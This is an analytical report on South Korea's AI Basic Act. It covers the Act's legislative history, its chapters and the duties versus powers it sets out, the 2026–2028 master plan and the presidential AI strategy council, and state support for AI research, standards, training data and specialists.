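# South Korea's AI Basic Act as industrial policy and the goal of becoming a top-three AI power

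## The AI Basic Act and the goal it serves

South Korea's AI Basic Act regulates artificial intelligence and commits the state to building up the country's AI industry. The National Assembly passed it in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Only the European Union had enacted a comprehensive AI law before. The chapters on ethics, company duties and penalties fill 12 of the Act's 46 articles. Most of the others cover government support for the industry through planning, research support, training data, data centres and help for startups.

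South Korea aims to rank third in the world in AI, behind only the United States and China. Science ministers in two successive governments have presented the AI Basic Act as a step towards that goal. How far the Act serves it depends on which government programmes are based on the Act, which are based on other laws, and which are based only on the yearly budget.

### Act, decree and budget

"Basic act" is the literal translation of the Korean *gibonbeop*. CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a Georgetown University research centre's English translation of the same law, uses "framework act", following Korean guidelines for legal translation.

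A basic act names the bodies responsible for a field of policy and sets its general direction, which can lean towards control or promotion. *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계* (양, 2025), a study of the Act and social security, places the Korean law between a European type that stresses rights and an American type built around industry, with somewhat more weight on industry. The Ministry of Science and ICT (the science ministry), which administers the Act, also described it as "focused more on industrial promotion than regulation" when it took effect, according to Asia Business Daily's *Implementation of the AI Basic Act*.

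A basic act ranks no higher than any other statute, so the Assembly can still pass separate laws on parts of the same field. *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (김, 2026) reports that by 19 October 2026 the current Assembly had received 477 bills mentioning AI in about 29 months, compared with 170 in the previous Assembly's full four years. On 6 November 2026 the Presidential Council on National Artificial Intelligence Strategy, which decides national AI policy, adopted a rule that ministries should amend the AI Basic Act or another existing law before they write a new one. Defence and national security are exempt from the rule because the Act does not apply to them. The Council also allowed separate laws where speed matters to an industry's competitiveness, and gave data centres as the example.

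The enforcement decree is a presidential decree that fills in important details the Act leaves open. It goes through legal review and the Cabinet, but the Assembly does not vote on it. The Act imposes safety obligations on very large AI systems, but the decree sets the size threshold, which the November 2025 draft put at 10^26 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) over the whole of a system's training. On the promotional side, the Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defined in six articles which research, data and adoption projects the state may support, and covered matters such as the designation of AI clusters in three more. The ministry also issues notices and guidelines under the decree, and had two notices and five guidelines in draft at the time.

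None of these instruments provides funding. The Assembly votes on the state budget separately each year, so a programme with a clear legal basis can still receive no money. In its November 2025 release, for example, the ministry promised to help companies pay for AI verification, certification and impact assessments, all of which the Act covers, but said it was still planning to secure the budget.

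### From 19 bills to a law in force

The ministry traces the Act to a first bill in July 2020. A later version, proposed in December 2022, gained momentum when the EU moved ahead with its own AI Act, but lapsed in May 2024 when that Assembly's term ended, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act and Mobile Phone Subsidy Law Abolition Bill*. Members of the next Assembly introduced 19 new bills. Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024), a note by a Seoul law firm, lists five from the ruling party, 12 from the opposition and two sponsored jointly by members of both. On 13 November 2024, the policy chiefs of the ruling and opposition parties agreed to go ahead.

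The merged bill cleared its first committee on 26 November, the judiciary committee on 17 December and the full Assembly on 26 December. The final vote was 260 in favour and one against, with three abstentions, according to Asia Business Daily's *Passage of AI Basic Act and Abolition of Dantong Act*. Earlier that month, President Yoon Suk Yeol had declared martial law and the Assembly had impeached him. Choi's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* contrasts these events with the "overwhelming bipartisan support" for the bill.

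The government promulgated the law on 21 January 2025 as Act No. 20676, and it took effect a year later. In between, on 4 June 2025, Lee Jae-myung became president. His first campaign pledge was to make South Korea one of the top three AI powers. He chose Bae Kyung-hoon, the former head of the LG group's AI arm, LG AI Research, as science minister. Bae now also holds the rank of deputy prime minister.

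Bae set out the new government's plans in his inaugural speech on 17 July 2025, half a year before the AI Basic Act was due to take effect. According to MLex's (2025) summary, he promised to expand the country's AI infrastructure quickly, including a national AI computing centre and a sixth national supercomputer, and to work promptly on the decrees under the Act.

The Assembly amended the Act before it took effect. A bill merging nine proposals passed on 30 December 2025, and the government promulgated it on 20 January 2026 as Act No. 21311. Its additions include provisions on research institutes, public purchasing of AI products and help with users' costs. MLex's *First amendment to South Korea's AI Basic Act approved* (2025) describes the amendment as largely giving a legal basis to initiatives that began after the original vote. The Council is the clearest example. Shin & Kim's *‘AI 컨트롤타워’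 국가인공지능전략위원회 구성 본격화* (2025) explains that a presidential decree of 4 September 2025 changed its name from the National AI Committee, enlarged it from 45 members to 50 and widened its remit. The Assembly wrote the new name into the Act almost four months later. Because the policy preceded the statute in this case, officials who credit the law with a programme may be overstating its role.

Part of the amendment took effect with the Act on 22 January 2026. The provisions that needed a revised decree took effect on 21 July, according to 이데일리's *AI기본법 시행 반년…'세계 두 번째' 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026). In October, *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과…데이터 연계·개방 의무화* (이, 2026) reported that another amendment had passed, on sharing training data from state-funded projects.

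### The six chapters

The amended text, in the English version listed under the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026), runs as follows.

| Chapter | Articles | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| I. General provisions | 1–5 | Purpose, definitions, principles, scope |
| II. System for development and trust | 6–12 | Master plan, the Council, AI Policy Center, AI Safety Institute |
| III. Technology and industry | 13–26 | Research, standards, training data, adoption, startups, skilled people, clusters, test sites, data centres |
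| IV. Ethics and trustworthiness | 27–36 | Ethics principles, transparency, safety, high-impact AI, representatives of foreign companies |
| V. Supplementary provisions | 37–41 | Funding, statistics, delegation, investigations |
| VI. Penalties | 42–43 | Penalty provisions and administrative fines |

The promotional half consists of Chapters II and III and Article 37, on expanding financial resources for the AI industry. Chapter III is the longest, with 17 articles. Three of them have numbers that were not in the original Act. Article 17-2 covers help with the cost of AI products, and Articles 22-2 and 22-3 cover research institutes.

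The division has exceptions. Chapter II also provides for the AI Safety Institute, which is meant to guard against the risks of AI, and Chapter IV includes an article on state support for safety certification. The number of articles also does not measure their force, since a single sentence that binds companies can matter more than several that allow the state to give grants.

Chapter IV contains the regulatory half of the Act. A company that offers generative AI, or AI for sensitive uses, must tell users in advance that the service runs on AI, and must make it clear when realistic images or sound are AI-generated. Developers of the largest systems have safety obligations. Stricter rules apply to "high-impact AI", meaning AI used in areas that the Act lists as seriously affecting life, safety or basic rights, including health care, energy supply, hiring and loan decisions. Companies responsible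 for these systems must manage risks, explain results, protect users and keep a person in charge. Kim reported in *South Korea enforces world's first comprehensive AI law* that, in the government's view, only highly autonomous vehicles (Level 4 or above) qualified as high-impact at first. Foreign companies above a certain size must appoint a representative in Korea. Fines go up to 30 million won (about $20,000), and the ministry has postponed enforcing them for at least a year.

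### What the state must do and what it may do

Articles that provide for support vary widely in how much they commit to, and the Korean verb ending usually marks the difference. *Hayeoya handa* means "must," and *hal su itda* means "may."

Article 6 of the AI Basic Act requires the science minister to draw up a master plan with the other ministries concerned every three years. The plan must cover promoting AI technology and industry and strengthening national competitiveness. Article 17-2 allows, but does not require, the state and local governments to pay all or part of the cost of AI products and services for people who have difficulty using them, as Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) explains.

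English accounts tend to be unclear about whether the plan is mandatory. Asia Business Daily's report of the vote said the ministry "must" produce it, but its article *"Not the End but the Beginning" AI Basic Act Passed* described the minister as "authorized" to do so. The law firm's Korean summary of Article 6 uses the "must" form.

Even a duty may require less than it seems to. Article 6 requires the minister to publish a plan, but a thin plan would meet that requirement. A power is useful even before anyone exercises it, because a ministry that wants to start a subsidy can cite the relevant article when it asks for money, and its officials know they are acting within the law. But whether the subsidy is introduced depends on the ministry and the yearly budget, and can change from year to year.

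### Who says the law will make Korea third

Three people matter most in what follows. President Lee chairs the Council. Bae runs the ministry that administers the Act and writes its decree. Ha Jung-woo has been the Council's standing vice chair, a full-time, minister-level post, since August 2026. He headed the AI Innovation Center at Naver Cloud, part of the Korean internet company Naver, before becoming the country's first presidential AI secretary. He then left to run for parliament, lost, and returned after four months (Nam, 2026, *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*). Lee Hae-min, a former member of the Assembly and one of the sponsors of the original 19 bills, has taken Ha's old post as secretary.

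Bae made his best-known claim for the legislation on 12 November 2025, when his ministry opened the draft enforcement decree to 40 days of public comment. In the ministry's release, he called the draft an "institutional cornerstone" for securing South Korea's position "as one of the world's top three AI powers". Asia Business Daily's *Enforcement Decree of AI Basic Act Open for Public Comment* translated the second phrase more loosely, as becoming "a global leader in AI".

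He was speaking about the decree, not the Act itself. The distinction is small, since the decree exists only to carry out the Act, but it means he was referring to the rules that determine which projects qualify for support and which systems count as high-impact. The government has at times described the Act more modestly. When the December 2025 amendment passed, Bae said he wanted the law to be "a strong partner" in the industry's growth, as Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Amendment Passes National Assembly* reported. In May 2026, according to Shin & Kim, the ministry called the amended Act an institutional foundation for developing the domestic AI industry, a description that includes no world ranking.

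Bae's predecessor, Yoo Sang-im, who was science minister under President Yoon, had already made the larger claim. On the day the Act passed, he called it an important milestone in the country's leap to the top three (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2024). He also gave a reason, which Bae's sentence lacks. He said the law would remove uncertainty for companies and so encourage large investments by business and the state. That mechanism could be checked, but it depends on investors' confidence and would apply to almost any clear and stable AI law, whether or not it had a chapter on promotion.

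Both ministers were promoting their own ministry's work, so their statements are poor evidence that the law will have the effect they describe. The statements are better evidence of continuity, since the goal kept almost the same wording through an impeachment and a change of the party in power.

The goal of becoming a top-three AI power is the stated vision of the first master plan, 국가인공지능전략위원회's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), which covers 2026 to 2028. The Act itself does not contain the goal. Article 1 gives the law's purpose as protecting human rights and dignity, improving the quality of life and strengthening national competitiveness, without mentioning a rank. Article 6 requires the science minister to produce a master plan, but a later government could set a different goal in the next one without amending the Act.

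## The three-year master plan and the council that approves it

Article 6 of the AI Basic Act requires the science minister to produce a national AI plan every three years. The Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) translates the plan's Korean name, *gibon gyehoek*, as "master plan", while many other English accounts call it the "basic plan".

Shin & Kim's Korean summary of the article uses *suriphayeoya hamnida* ("must establish"), so the English accounts that say the minister "may" make the plan are wrong.

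### How Article 6 works

The Ministry of Justice Electronic Portal's *The Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence of the Republic of Korea* (2025), a Vietnamese article-by-article account of the original Act, sets out the procedure. The minister first asks the heads of the other ministries concerned and of local governments for their views, and may request documents from them and from public institutions. The Council must then review and approve the draft. Later changes follow the same procedure unless they are minor. The minister must carry out the plan as well as write it.

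The Act also lists what the plan must contain:

- the basic direction of AI policy
- the training of skilled people and the foundations of the industry
- laws, institutions and ethics for a healthy AI society
- sources of money and priorities for investment
- the fairness, transparency, accountability and safety of AI
- the response to changes in education, work, the economy and culture

The minister can add anything else he considers necessary to promote the industry and strengthen international cooperation. The list sets no minimum funding level and doesn't specify how precise targets must be.

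An amendment of December 2025 also requires the state to involve people who have difficulty using AI when it makes policy. Shin & Kim report that the science ministry's draft decree of May 2026 widened this group to include jobseekers, women returning to work after a career break, farmers, fishers and employees of small firms outside the capital region. The first master plan was already three months old by then, so many of these people will get their first real chance to shape a plan with the next one.

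That next plan should start in 2029. President Lee's single five-year term runs until June 2030, so his government will normally write it too. A successor with other priorities could seek changes before the third plan, because the president chairs the Council, which can approve them at any time.

### What the Council can do

Article 7 puts the Council under the president. Its other members are ministers, senior presidential officials and outside experts whom the president appoints. The September 2025 decree that renamed the Council also raised the number of vice chairs from one to three and made the non-government vice chair's post full-time. The ministers of defence, health, the environment, labour and small businesses joined as members.

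Under the same decree, the Council now also sets a national vision and long-term strategy for AI, coordinates policies and projects between ministries, and checks whether ministries deliver. Shin & Kim expected these changes to turn it from an advisory body into one that makes strategy. The December 2025 amendment then expanded the Council's membership and mandate in the Act itself, according to *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, a guide by the international law firm DLA Piper.

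Under Article 8, the Council approves the master plan and reviews how ministries carry it out. It also decides on strategies for research and investment, plans for infrastructure such as data centres, and measures to bring AI into manufacturing, services and the public sector. It identifies rules that hold the AI industry back and seeks to improve them, and it considers the rules for high-impact AI.

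The Council can make recommendations to ministries and AI companies about the proper use, ethics and safety of AI. *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy*, a report by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, explains that if the Council recommends changing a law, though, the ministry responsible must draw up a plan for making the improvement. Any change to a statute still needs a vote in the Assembly.

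At least three statutes govern public and private data in Korea, and four committees handle supervision and dispute settlement. In the master plan, the Council gave itself until the end of June 2026 to design a single structure, with a national chief technology officer, chief AI officer and chief data officer. The ministries concerned then had until the end of September to plan its implementation and until the end of December to submit a bill to the Assembly.

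Article 11 lets the science minister designate an AI Policy Center, which supplies expertise for the master plan, studies how AI affects the economy and daily life, forecasts trends and researches possible legislation. *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, an analysis by the Stimson Center, another Washington think tank, listed the AI Policy Center among the bodies the government needed to prepare before the Act took effect, and judged the preparations made in 2025 insufficient. The policy center opened in June 2026, four months after the date of the first plan. That was too late to help write the plan, but the center's research can still influence how ministries carry it out.

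### The first plan

The first master plan bears the names of 국가인공지능전략위원회 (the Council) and the science ministry. It is titled the Korea AI Action Plan and subtitled as the master plan for 2026 to 2028.

Work on the plan began when the Council launched on 8 September 2025. Over the next three months, the Council's subcommittees and task forces held about 100 meetings and a two-day debate. A group of vice-ministers who serve as their ministries' chief AI officers also discussed the text. The Council had a draft in November, presented it to some 330 organisations on 30 December and invited public comments before settling the final version.

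Article 6 has the minister write the plan and the Council approve it. But ITIF's description of the Council's first meeting listed the plan as led by the Council, so the body responsible for approving the text also led the drafting. Most of the work was also finished before the Act took effect on 22 January 2026, and Lee's government would very probably have published an AI plan without Article 6. The article matters more for later plans, since it requires the minister to produce another in three years and prescribes the subjects.

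The plan has three parts, which the Council calls policy pillars, and 12 fields.

| Pillar | Fields | One of its aims |
|---|---|---|
| An ecosystem for AI innovation | Computing, data and security infrastructure; next-generation technology; skilled people; AI models; regulatory reform | Enough computing power and data for anyone developing AI services |
| AI across the whole country | Industry; public services; regions; culture; defence | Faster adoption of AI by the armed forces |
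| A "global AI basic society" | Work, welfare, education and health; international initiatives | Welfare that reaches people who have not applied for it |

None of the 12 fields has trust or safety in its name, although Article 6 requires the plan to cover both. Recommendations on protecting AI systems from attack come under infrastructure. Defence has its own field, even though the Act does not apply to it. The master plan is therefore broader than the Act, so a programme's inclusion in the plan is weak evidence that it is based on the Act.

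The fields are divided into 99 tasks. Each opens with an explanation of the problem, followed by recommendations that normally name a ministry and a deadline. There are 326 recommendations in all, and despite the name, the plan's summary describes them as measures that ministries have to carry out.

The science ministry is responsible for 121 of them, or 37%. The education ministry has 32, the industry ministry 31, the interior ministry 25 and the defence ministry 23. Most of the work belongs to bodies that the science minister does not run. As a deputy prime minister he outranks their heads, but he needs the Council, and the president who chairs it, to make them meet deadlines.

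Most of those deadlines fall in 2026. Ministries had to carry out 81 recommendations in the first quarter and another 185 by the end of the year, leaving 60 for 2027 and later. The plan is dated February, so ministries had at most two months to meet the first-quarter deadline. They had taken part in the drafting, though, so many of the 81 were probably already under way.

Many of the early deadlines also require little more than a document. The first 13 tasks, which cover infrastructure and part of the field on next-generation technology, contain 16 deadlines in the first quarter of 2026. Thirteen of those deadlines are for a plan, a strategy, a roadmap or a package of measures. The other three are for a quality standard for public data, a consultation on research data and the founding of a research institute. Later deadlines are more demanding. They include the plan's targets for buying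 GPUs (the chips most used to train and run large AI models) and the opening of a superintelligence institute.

### Two recommendations in detail

K-Moonshot, one of the 13, is a strategy for using AI in scientific research. The Council followed the example of the Genesis Mission, which the US government announced in November 2025 to link federal scientific data, supercomputers and laboratories on one platform and automate parts of the research process. The Council believes Korea should concentrate on the fields where its research and industry are already strong.

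The Council asked the science ministry to adopt the K-Moonshot strategy by the end of March 2026. Half of the strategy is a national platform that combines research data, GPUs, AI models and autonomous laboratories, where machines run experiments with little human help. For the other half, the ministry must choose strategic fields and difficult scientific problems, then fund research programmes to solve them.

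The platform depends on several other recommendations in the Council's plan. By the same date, the ministry was to found a National Science AI Institute to operate the platform, manage data and develop frontier models, which are among the most capable in the world. The ministry also had to produce a policy for giving scientists better access to GPUs. But it has until the end of 2027 to set national standards for describing research data and checking its quality. If the ministry keeps to this timetable, the institute will be well over a year old before it has a full set of common standards for the data it manages.

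Publishing a strategy is enough to meet the K-Moonshot deadline. The plan sets no deadline for the platform to improve Korean science, and it will take years to find out whether the platform does.

The AI Basic Act plays a modest part in K-Moonshot. Article 13 gives the government a general power to support AI research, and Article 6 is the legal basis for the plan that sets the deadline. However, the Council wanted a separate law for the rules on research data, and the chips and research programmes need money from the yearly budget.

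The Council's recommendation on training data has a clearer outcome, which involves the Act. Korea has around 200 data platforms and a central service meant to connect them. The Council found that the platforms lacked common standards, that some of the data was out of date, and that ministries often had no duty or budget to connect their data. It asked the science ministry to have a new national platform running by the end of 2026.

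The Council also wanted publicly funded projects to share what they produce. The science ministry was to introduce a bill by the end of June 2026 requiring these projects to register their training data on AI Hub, the state's online collection of such data, unless the data was sensitive or someone held exclusive rights to it. Rather than wait for the Assembly, the Council asked the budget ministry to add the same requirement to its spending guidelines by the end of the year and apply it to every project from 2027.

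The amendment on training data that the Assembly had passed by October 2026 closely matches this recommendation. The plan may not have caused the amendment, though, because members of the Assembly can introduce their own bills.

 

### Delivery by November 2026

If ministries keep to the timetable, they will have carried out 266 of the 326 recommendations, about 82%, by the end of 2026. The full Council met on 6 November for the first time since it settled the plan in February, according to *하정우 부위원장 “AI기본법 중심으로 부처별 입법 일관성 강화”* (조, 2026). Ha Jung-woo, the standing vice chair, led the meeting and said the Council, now in its second year, should concentrate on results that people and companies can feel.

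Eight months is a long gap between full meetings for a Council whose job includes checking delivery, particularly when a quarter of the deadlines fell in the first two months. The subcommittees and the ministries' chief AI officers can follow up in between, but only the full Council brings the ministers and outside experts together.

At the November meeting, the Council also created seven task forces for its most important projects, according to 박 (2026), *기본법 우선 등 'AI 입법 프레임워크' 나왔다…AI전략위, 7개 TF 신설*. This suggests the Council does not expect ministries to finish those projects without closer attention.

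A high completion rate could overstate progress, because ministries can meet many of the early deadlines by publishing a document. The Council also led the drafting of the plan it is checking, and it must carry out nine of the recommendations itself. Outcomes such as a new legal duty to share data, or a platform that researchers use, are better evidence of progress.

### The framework for AI legislation

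The Council's main decision on 6 November was a framework for AI legislation, which includes the rule on amending existing laws before writing new ones. It wanted to stop the growing number of AI bills from contradicting each other.

박 describes how the framework sorts AI laws into four areas: developing AI, spreading it through other industries, ensuring safety and trust, and preventing misuse. It also directs ministries to build on the AI Basic Act, close the legal gap in defence and security, make the rules more predictable for companies, and respond at once when AI causes harm. The last two aims can conflict, since a rapid response to a new harm may change the rules in ways companies could not have predicted.

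Ha presented the framework as a guide for ministries when they write or amend the laws they administer. Members of the Assembly can introduce bills without going through a ministry, so the framework alone cannot stop the flow of bills. Its influence on those bills will depend on how closely the governing party follows it.

### Is the Council a "master regulator"?

The framework gives the Council more say over legislation, a part of its role that ITIF had criticised before the Act took effect. According to ITIF, South Korea was the first country to combine national strategy, industrial promotion and regulation in a single AI statute. In its view, this increases both the potential benefit and the harm from mistakes, because a flaw in one part weakens the others. It considered the strategy and promotion broadly right and the regulation badly designed.

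ITIF objected to Article 8 because the power to recommend changes in the law makes the Council "a de facto master regulator". It argued that the health ministry understands the risks of medical AI, the financial regulator understands algorithmic trading, and the transport ministry is best placed to deal with self-driving vehicles. A central body with broad but shallow knowledge, it said, would write rules too rigid for safe products and too weak for dangerous ones. ITIF wanted the Assembly to remove the Council's power over regulation but leave it in charge of the master plan and allocating resources.

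An example in the plan supports the concern. Under regulatory reform, the Council, whose purpose is to advance AI, took a detailed position on when developers may train AI on copyrighted works, a specialised legal question. It favours licensing where a market for the works exists. Where none exists, developers could use a work first and pay later, provided the owner had not refused.

Yet "master regulator" overstates what Article 8 does. A ministry that receives a recommendation has to plan an improvement, but it works out the details itself. Much of the pressure to comply comes from the president, who chairs the Council and appoints the ministers on it. That pressure would remain even if the Assembly deleted the Council's power to make recommendations. The framework also lets ministries amend their own sector's laws, so rules for medical devices or vehicles can stay outside the AI Basic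 Act.

The case for central coordination is strongest where a problem involves several ministries, and ITIF accepts it for strategy and spending. For example, assembling enough health data to train medical AI took work from three ministries, none of which could instruct the others. The Council gave tasks to the health ministry, which runs the main health data platform; the defence ministry, which holds military medical records; and the science ministry, which has to connect the health platform to the national one.

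The same example shows why ITIF's proposed division would be hard to apply. The Council asked the health ministry for a way to combine public data with private hospitals' records, including a plan for legislation. Under ITIF's proposal, the Council could set that goal and direct money towards it, but could not press for any legal change it may require.

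## State support for research, standards, data and skilled people

Articles 13, 14, 15 and 21 of the AI Basic Act cover research, common standards, training data and skilled people, all of which an AI industry needs before it can sell much. They require the government to do a few things and allow it to do many more. The table is based on the Vietnamese account of the original Act on the Ministry of Justice Electronic Portal.

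| Article | The state must | The state may |
|---|---|---|
| 13. Research | Publish the results of the projects it supports | Support projects that develop AI or make it safer to use |
| 14. Standards | Cooperate with international standards bodies | Issue standards, encourage companies to follow them, support private standards work |
| 15. Training data | Pursue policies on training data and run a single system that supplies it | Fund data projects, produce datasets, charge users fees |
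| 21. Skilled people | Train and support AI specialists | Attract specialists from abroad |

Two of the duties, running the data system and training specialists, are expensive. The Act sets no minimum spending for either, so the ministry could comply with both on a small budget.

### Research

Article 13 has two lists of projects that the government may support. One is about developing AI:

- studies of trends, technical levels and rules in Korea and abroad
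- research, development, testing and evaluation of AI technology
- spreading, transferring and commercialising the technology
- exchange of information, and cooperation between universities and companies

The other is about making AI safe and convenient to use:

- research on using AI to carry out Article 60(1) of an older law, the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization
- emergency-stop functions for AI products and services
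- design standards and technology that protect privacy
- ways of assessing AI's impact on society
- standards and technology that respect human dignity and basic rights
- education and public awareness
- any other project needed to protect people's rights, physical safety and property

The article describes projects without specifying who runs them, so universities, state institutes and companies can all benefit. The government must make the results easy for the public to obtain, which also helps other researchers, but it may delay publication or charge for use of the technology where the developer needs protection.

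The enforcement decree adds criteria that projects must meet to qualify for support. According to ITIF, the September 2025 draft required projects to fit national AI policy, help build and use training data, support industry and jobs, bring economic benefits and be technically feasible. The final decree also sets the scope and standards for support, according to Asia Business Daily. Criteria as broad as those in the draft would exclude very few projects, leaving the choice to the officials who run each programme.

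South Korea was funding AI research before Article 13 existed. In 2024 the science ministry chose four universities, KAIST, Korea University, Yonsei and POSTECH, to run a national AI research hub, which must therefore have a different legal basis. The Asia Business Daily's *AI G3 Leap* puts the investment at 36 billion won. The "G3" in the title refers to the same top-three goal that ministers now attach to the Act.

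The National R&D Innovation Act of 2020 is the main law on state research. It sets out how the ministry manages projects, and the ministry changes the terms of scientists' funding by changing the rules under it. 정 (2026), in *3대 메가 프로젝트 총력, 한국형 챗GPT 올해 나온다*, reports that the ministry planned to amend the Act's decree in July 2026 so that researchers who missed their target but did good work could get follow-up support. This change probably matters more to an AI laboratory than anything in Article 13.

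Either law could cover a newer programme. On 4 June 2026 the ministry launched a project to build AI models for biology, materials, chemistry, earth science, nuclear fusion, nuclear power and rechargeable batteries. The Asia Business Daily reports that it plans to spend 22.5 billion won between 2026 and 2029, which averages about 5.6 billion won a year across all seven fields. Article 13 clearly allows the project, but the ministry could have run it without the article, and the money comes from the research budget.

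### Does Article 13 fix research priorities?

ITIF objects that the article writes ethics and safety research into law and so "effectively predetermines what government-backed research should focus on". It fears that money will go to less urgent or less promising work, and that Korea will diverge from AI development elsewhere. It wants the Assembly to delete the priorities and let the ministry keep a flexible research roadmap.

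The Act's lists of AI development and safety projects are examples of what the government can fund. It "may" support these projects, so it can leave any of them without money, and neither list reserves a share of the budget for anything. The development list includes research on AI technology of every kind, which ITIF's summary of the article omits, and the safety list ends with a catch-all item.

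None of the June 2026 project's seven fields appears in the safety list. Korea already has something close to the roadmap ITIF asks for in its master plan, which sets research priorities every three years. Some of these priorities are more binding than Article 13. In the first plan, the National AI Strategy Committee (국가인공지능전략위원회) told the science ministry to raise spending on next-generation security technology, including AI and quantum security, to about 3% of the whole research budget by the end of 2030, although no article of the Act required that figure.

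A weaker version of ITIF's objection holds. A topic named in a statute is easier to defend in budget talks than one left out, and removing it from the statute takes a vote in the Assembly. Emergency-stop functions have this advantage over batteries because the Act names them. But the ministry can still fail to get funding for a named topic, or decide not to seek it.

### Standards

Article 14 lets the government issue, revise, withdraw and circulate standards for AI technology, training data, and safety and reliability. The government may also research national and international standards and support standards work by private bodies. Companies that want their products to work with other systems could benefit, especially if they export.

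ITIF thinks the government should let industry write the standards. It says officials should bring companies together and help them take part in international forums, while recognised standards bodies do the technical work. It argues that standards written by officials may fall behind industry practice and fail to gain wide use abroad.

ITIF reads the law correctly on this point. Issuing standards is the first power on the list, and the government can use it without a request from industry. The article limits the damage a bad standard could do, because the government may only announce it and encourage companies to comply. Companies can follow an international standard instead. ITIF seems to consider this a smaller problem than Article 13, since it asked the ministry to settle the issue in the enforcement decree rather than asking the Assembly to amend the article. Asia Business Daily's summary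 of the final decree covers research, training data and adoption but doesn't mention standards.

The master plan asks the interior ministry for a new quality standard for public data, including a procedure for keeping the data up to date. The government is the natural choice to write that standard because it owns the data. The plan also asks the science ministry to produce, by the end of 2026, sector-specific models for valuing private companies' data and certifying its quality. ITIF's worry applies more strongly to these models, because an optional certificate can become hard to refuse if a ministry later awards extra points for it in public tenders.

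### The training data platform

Article 15 contains the most concrete duty of the four articles. The science minister must set up and run an "integrated provision system", a single service that supplies and manages data for training AI. The minister must also consult other ministries and pursue policies that encourage organisations to produce, collect, manage, distribute and use such data. The government may fund data projects within its budget, but does not have to.

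According to ITIF's summary of the September 2025 draft decree, the system would let developers search for datasets in one place instead of visiting each ministry's site. It would also organise and track the datasets, check their quality and exchange information with other data systems. The final decree puts the science minister in charge of the system and defines the functions it must have.

The Act says the private sector should be able to use the data freely, but it also lets the minister charge for it. These provisions are consistent if "freely" means that anyone may use the system, with or without a fee. The draft decree allowed fees to vary by the type and use of data. It exempted public, nonprofit and educational users, so a startup might have to pay for a dataset that a university would get for free. It left the detailed rules to a ministerial ordinance.

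The state's AI Hub is the closest existing match for the system in Article 15. The national data platform that the Council wants would instead be a catalogue of where public and private datasets are held. Under the master plan, a state-funded project would put its training data on AI Hub and record the location in the catalogue, so that a developer could find the dataset through the catalogue and get it from AI Hub.

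Article 15 is a good legal basis for the science ministry's own service but a weak one for making other ministries join, because its duties fall on the science minister. The master plan therefore called for a bill requiring ministries to connect their platforms to the catalogue, in addition to the bill on registering data from state-funded projects.

Companies' own data is harder to get. The Council expects unpublished industrial data and personal information to become more important to AI developers, and nobody can use either without the owner's consent. It asked the science ministry to work with the tax service and others on rewards for owners who share or donate data, including tax credits, tailored advice, priority use of state infrastructure and extra points in government tenders. From the third quarter of 2026, the ministry was also to help pay for preparing datasets for sharing.

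The subsidy fits Article 15. Tax credits would need a change in tax law, but they may appeal more to a large manufacturer, which has little use for a small grant and could lose a lot if a competitor learned from its production data.

According to Digital Today, the December 2025 amendment requires the master plan to cover the standards and scope for releasing public data as training data, so Article 6 is the legal basis for that policy. A separate research data law covers data from scientific experiments. By July 2026 the science ministry was planning the law's detailed rules and wanted researchers to share all their data except where national security or a company's trade secrets were at stake.

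### Training specialists and attracting them from abroad

Article 21 requires the science minister to train and support AI specialists. It leaves the number, the level and the method to him. Students and working engineers are the obvious beneficiaries, and the government may also help foreign specialists and research institutes in six ways:

- surveying specialists at universities, institutes and companies abroad
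- building international networks to recruit them
- helping them find work in Korea
- helping Korean AI institutes expand abroad and foreign ones open in Korea
- supporting international AI conferences and events in Korea
- taking any other measure needed to attract them

CSET highlights these incentives for foreign experts in its short introduction to the Act. They are fairly modest. The list contains no visa, salary or research grant, though the last item is broad enough to allow a grant. The December 2025 amendment added more support for specialists. This support applied from 22 January 2026 because, as Shin & Kim explain, it did not have to wait for the revised decree.

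The master plan describes the problem more bluntly than the Act does. More AI specialists leave South Korea than arrive, and its inflow rate is among the lowest in OECD figures. According to the Council, professors and researchers at the best universities leave for higher pay, better research conditions, less hierarchy and their children's education. Specialists abroad who might come face complicated visas, uniform pay scales, a language barrier and difficulties with housing and schools. Many foreign students leave after earning their degrees in Korea.

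The ministry's plans for the second half of 2026, which 정 reported on 16 July, contain several numbers:

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Researchers and other skilled people to attract from abroad | About 600 by the end of 2026 |
| Master's and doctoral students with scholarships | 1.3% in mid-2026, 2.8% by the end of 2026, 10% by 2030 |
| New academic staff with basic research grants | 70% by 2030 |
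| People to receive some AI education | 5.14 million in 2026, through 12 ministries |

All of these figures except the 1.3% are targets, and only the last is specifically about AI. The 600 recruits will come from across science and engineering, so fewer than 600 will be AI specialists. The 5.14 million are members of the public learning to use AI, and very few will become specialists. The scholarship target is more relevant, since the share of graduate students with support would more than double in half a year if it were met, though it would still be below 3%.

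More specialised training is under way at universities. The ministry has been turning its "software-centred universities" (58 in 2025) into "AI-centred" ones, and it planned new AI colleges at four science and technology institutes. It also planned graduate schools, run with companies, for applying AI in industry. A new centre at KAIST will train people to start companies based on advanced AI research. KAIST runs the programme with POSTECH, another university and a hospital, with ministry support from July 2026 to December 2031.

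Article 21 covers all of these measures, but most of them did not depend on it. The AI-centred universities grew out of a programme that was running before the Act took effect. Grants for new academic staff are ordinary research funding. The justice ministry handles visas under immigration law, and the science ministry was to work with it under the master plan on easier visas and routes to citizenship, including two existing tracks called Top-Tier and K-STAR.

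Military service also affects the supply of AI researchers, but the science minister can only cooperate with the bodies that run it. Korean men can do their service as researchers at approved institutions. The Council asked the defence ministry and the conscription agency to favour people working in AI, approve more institutions and secure enough places. The changes are to start in 2027, and could matter more to a young man finishing a doctorate than any programme under Article 21.

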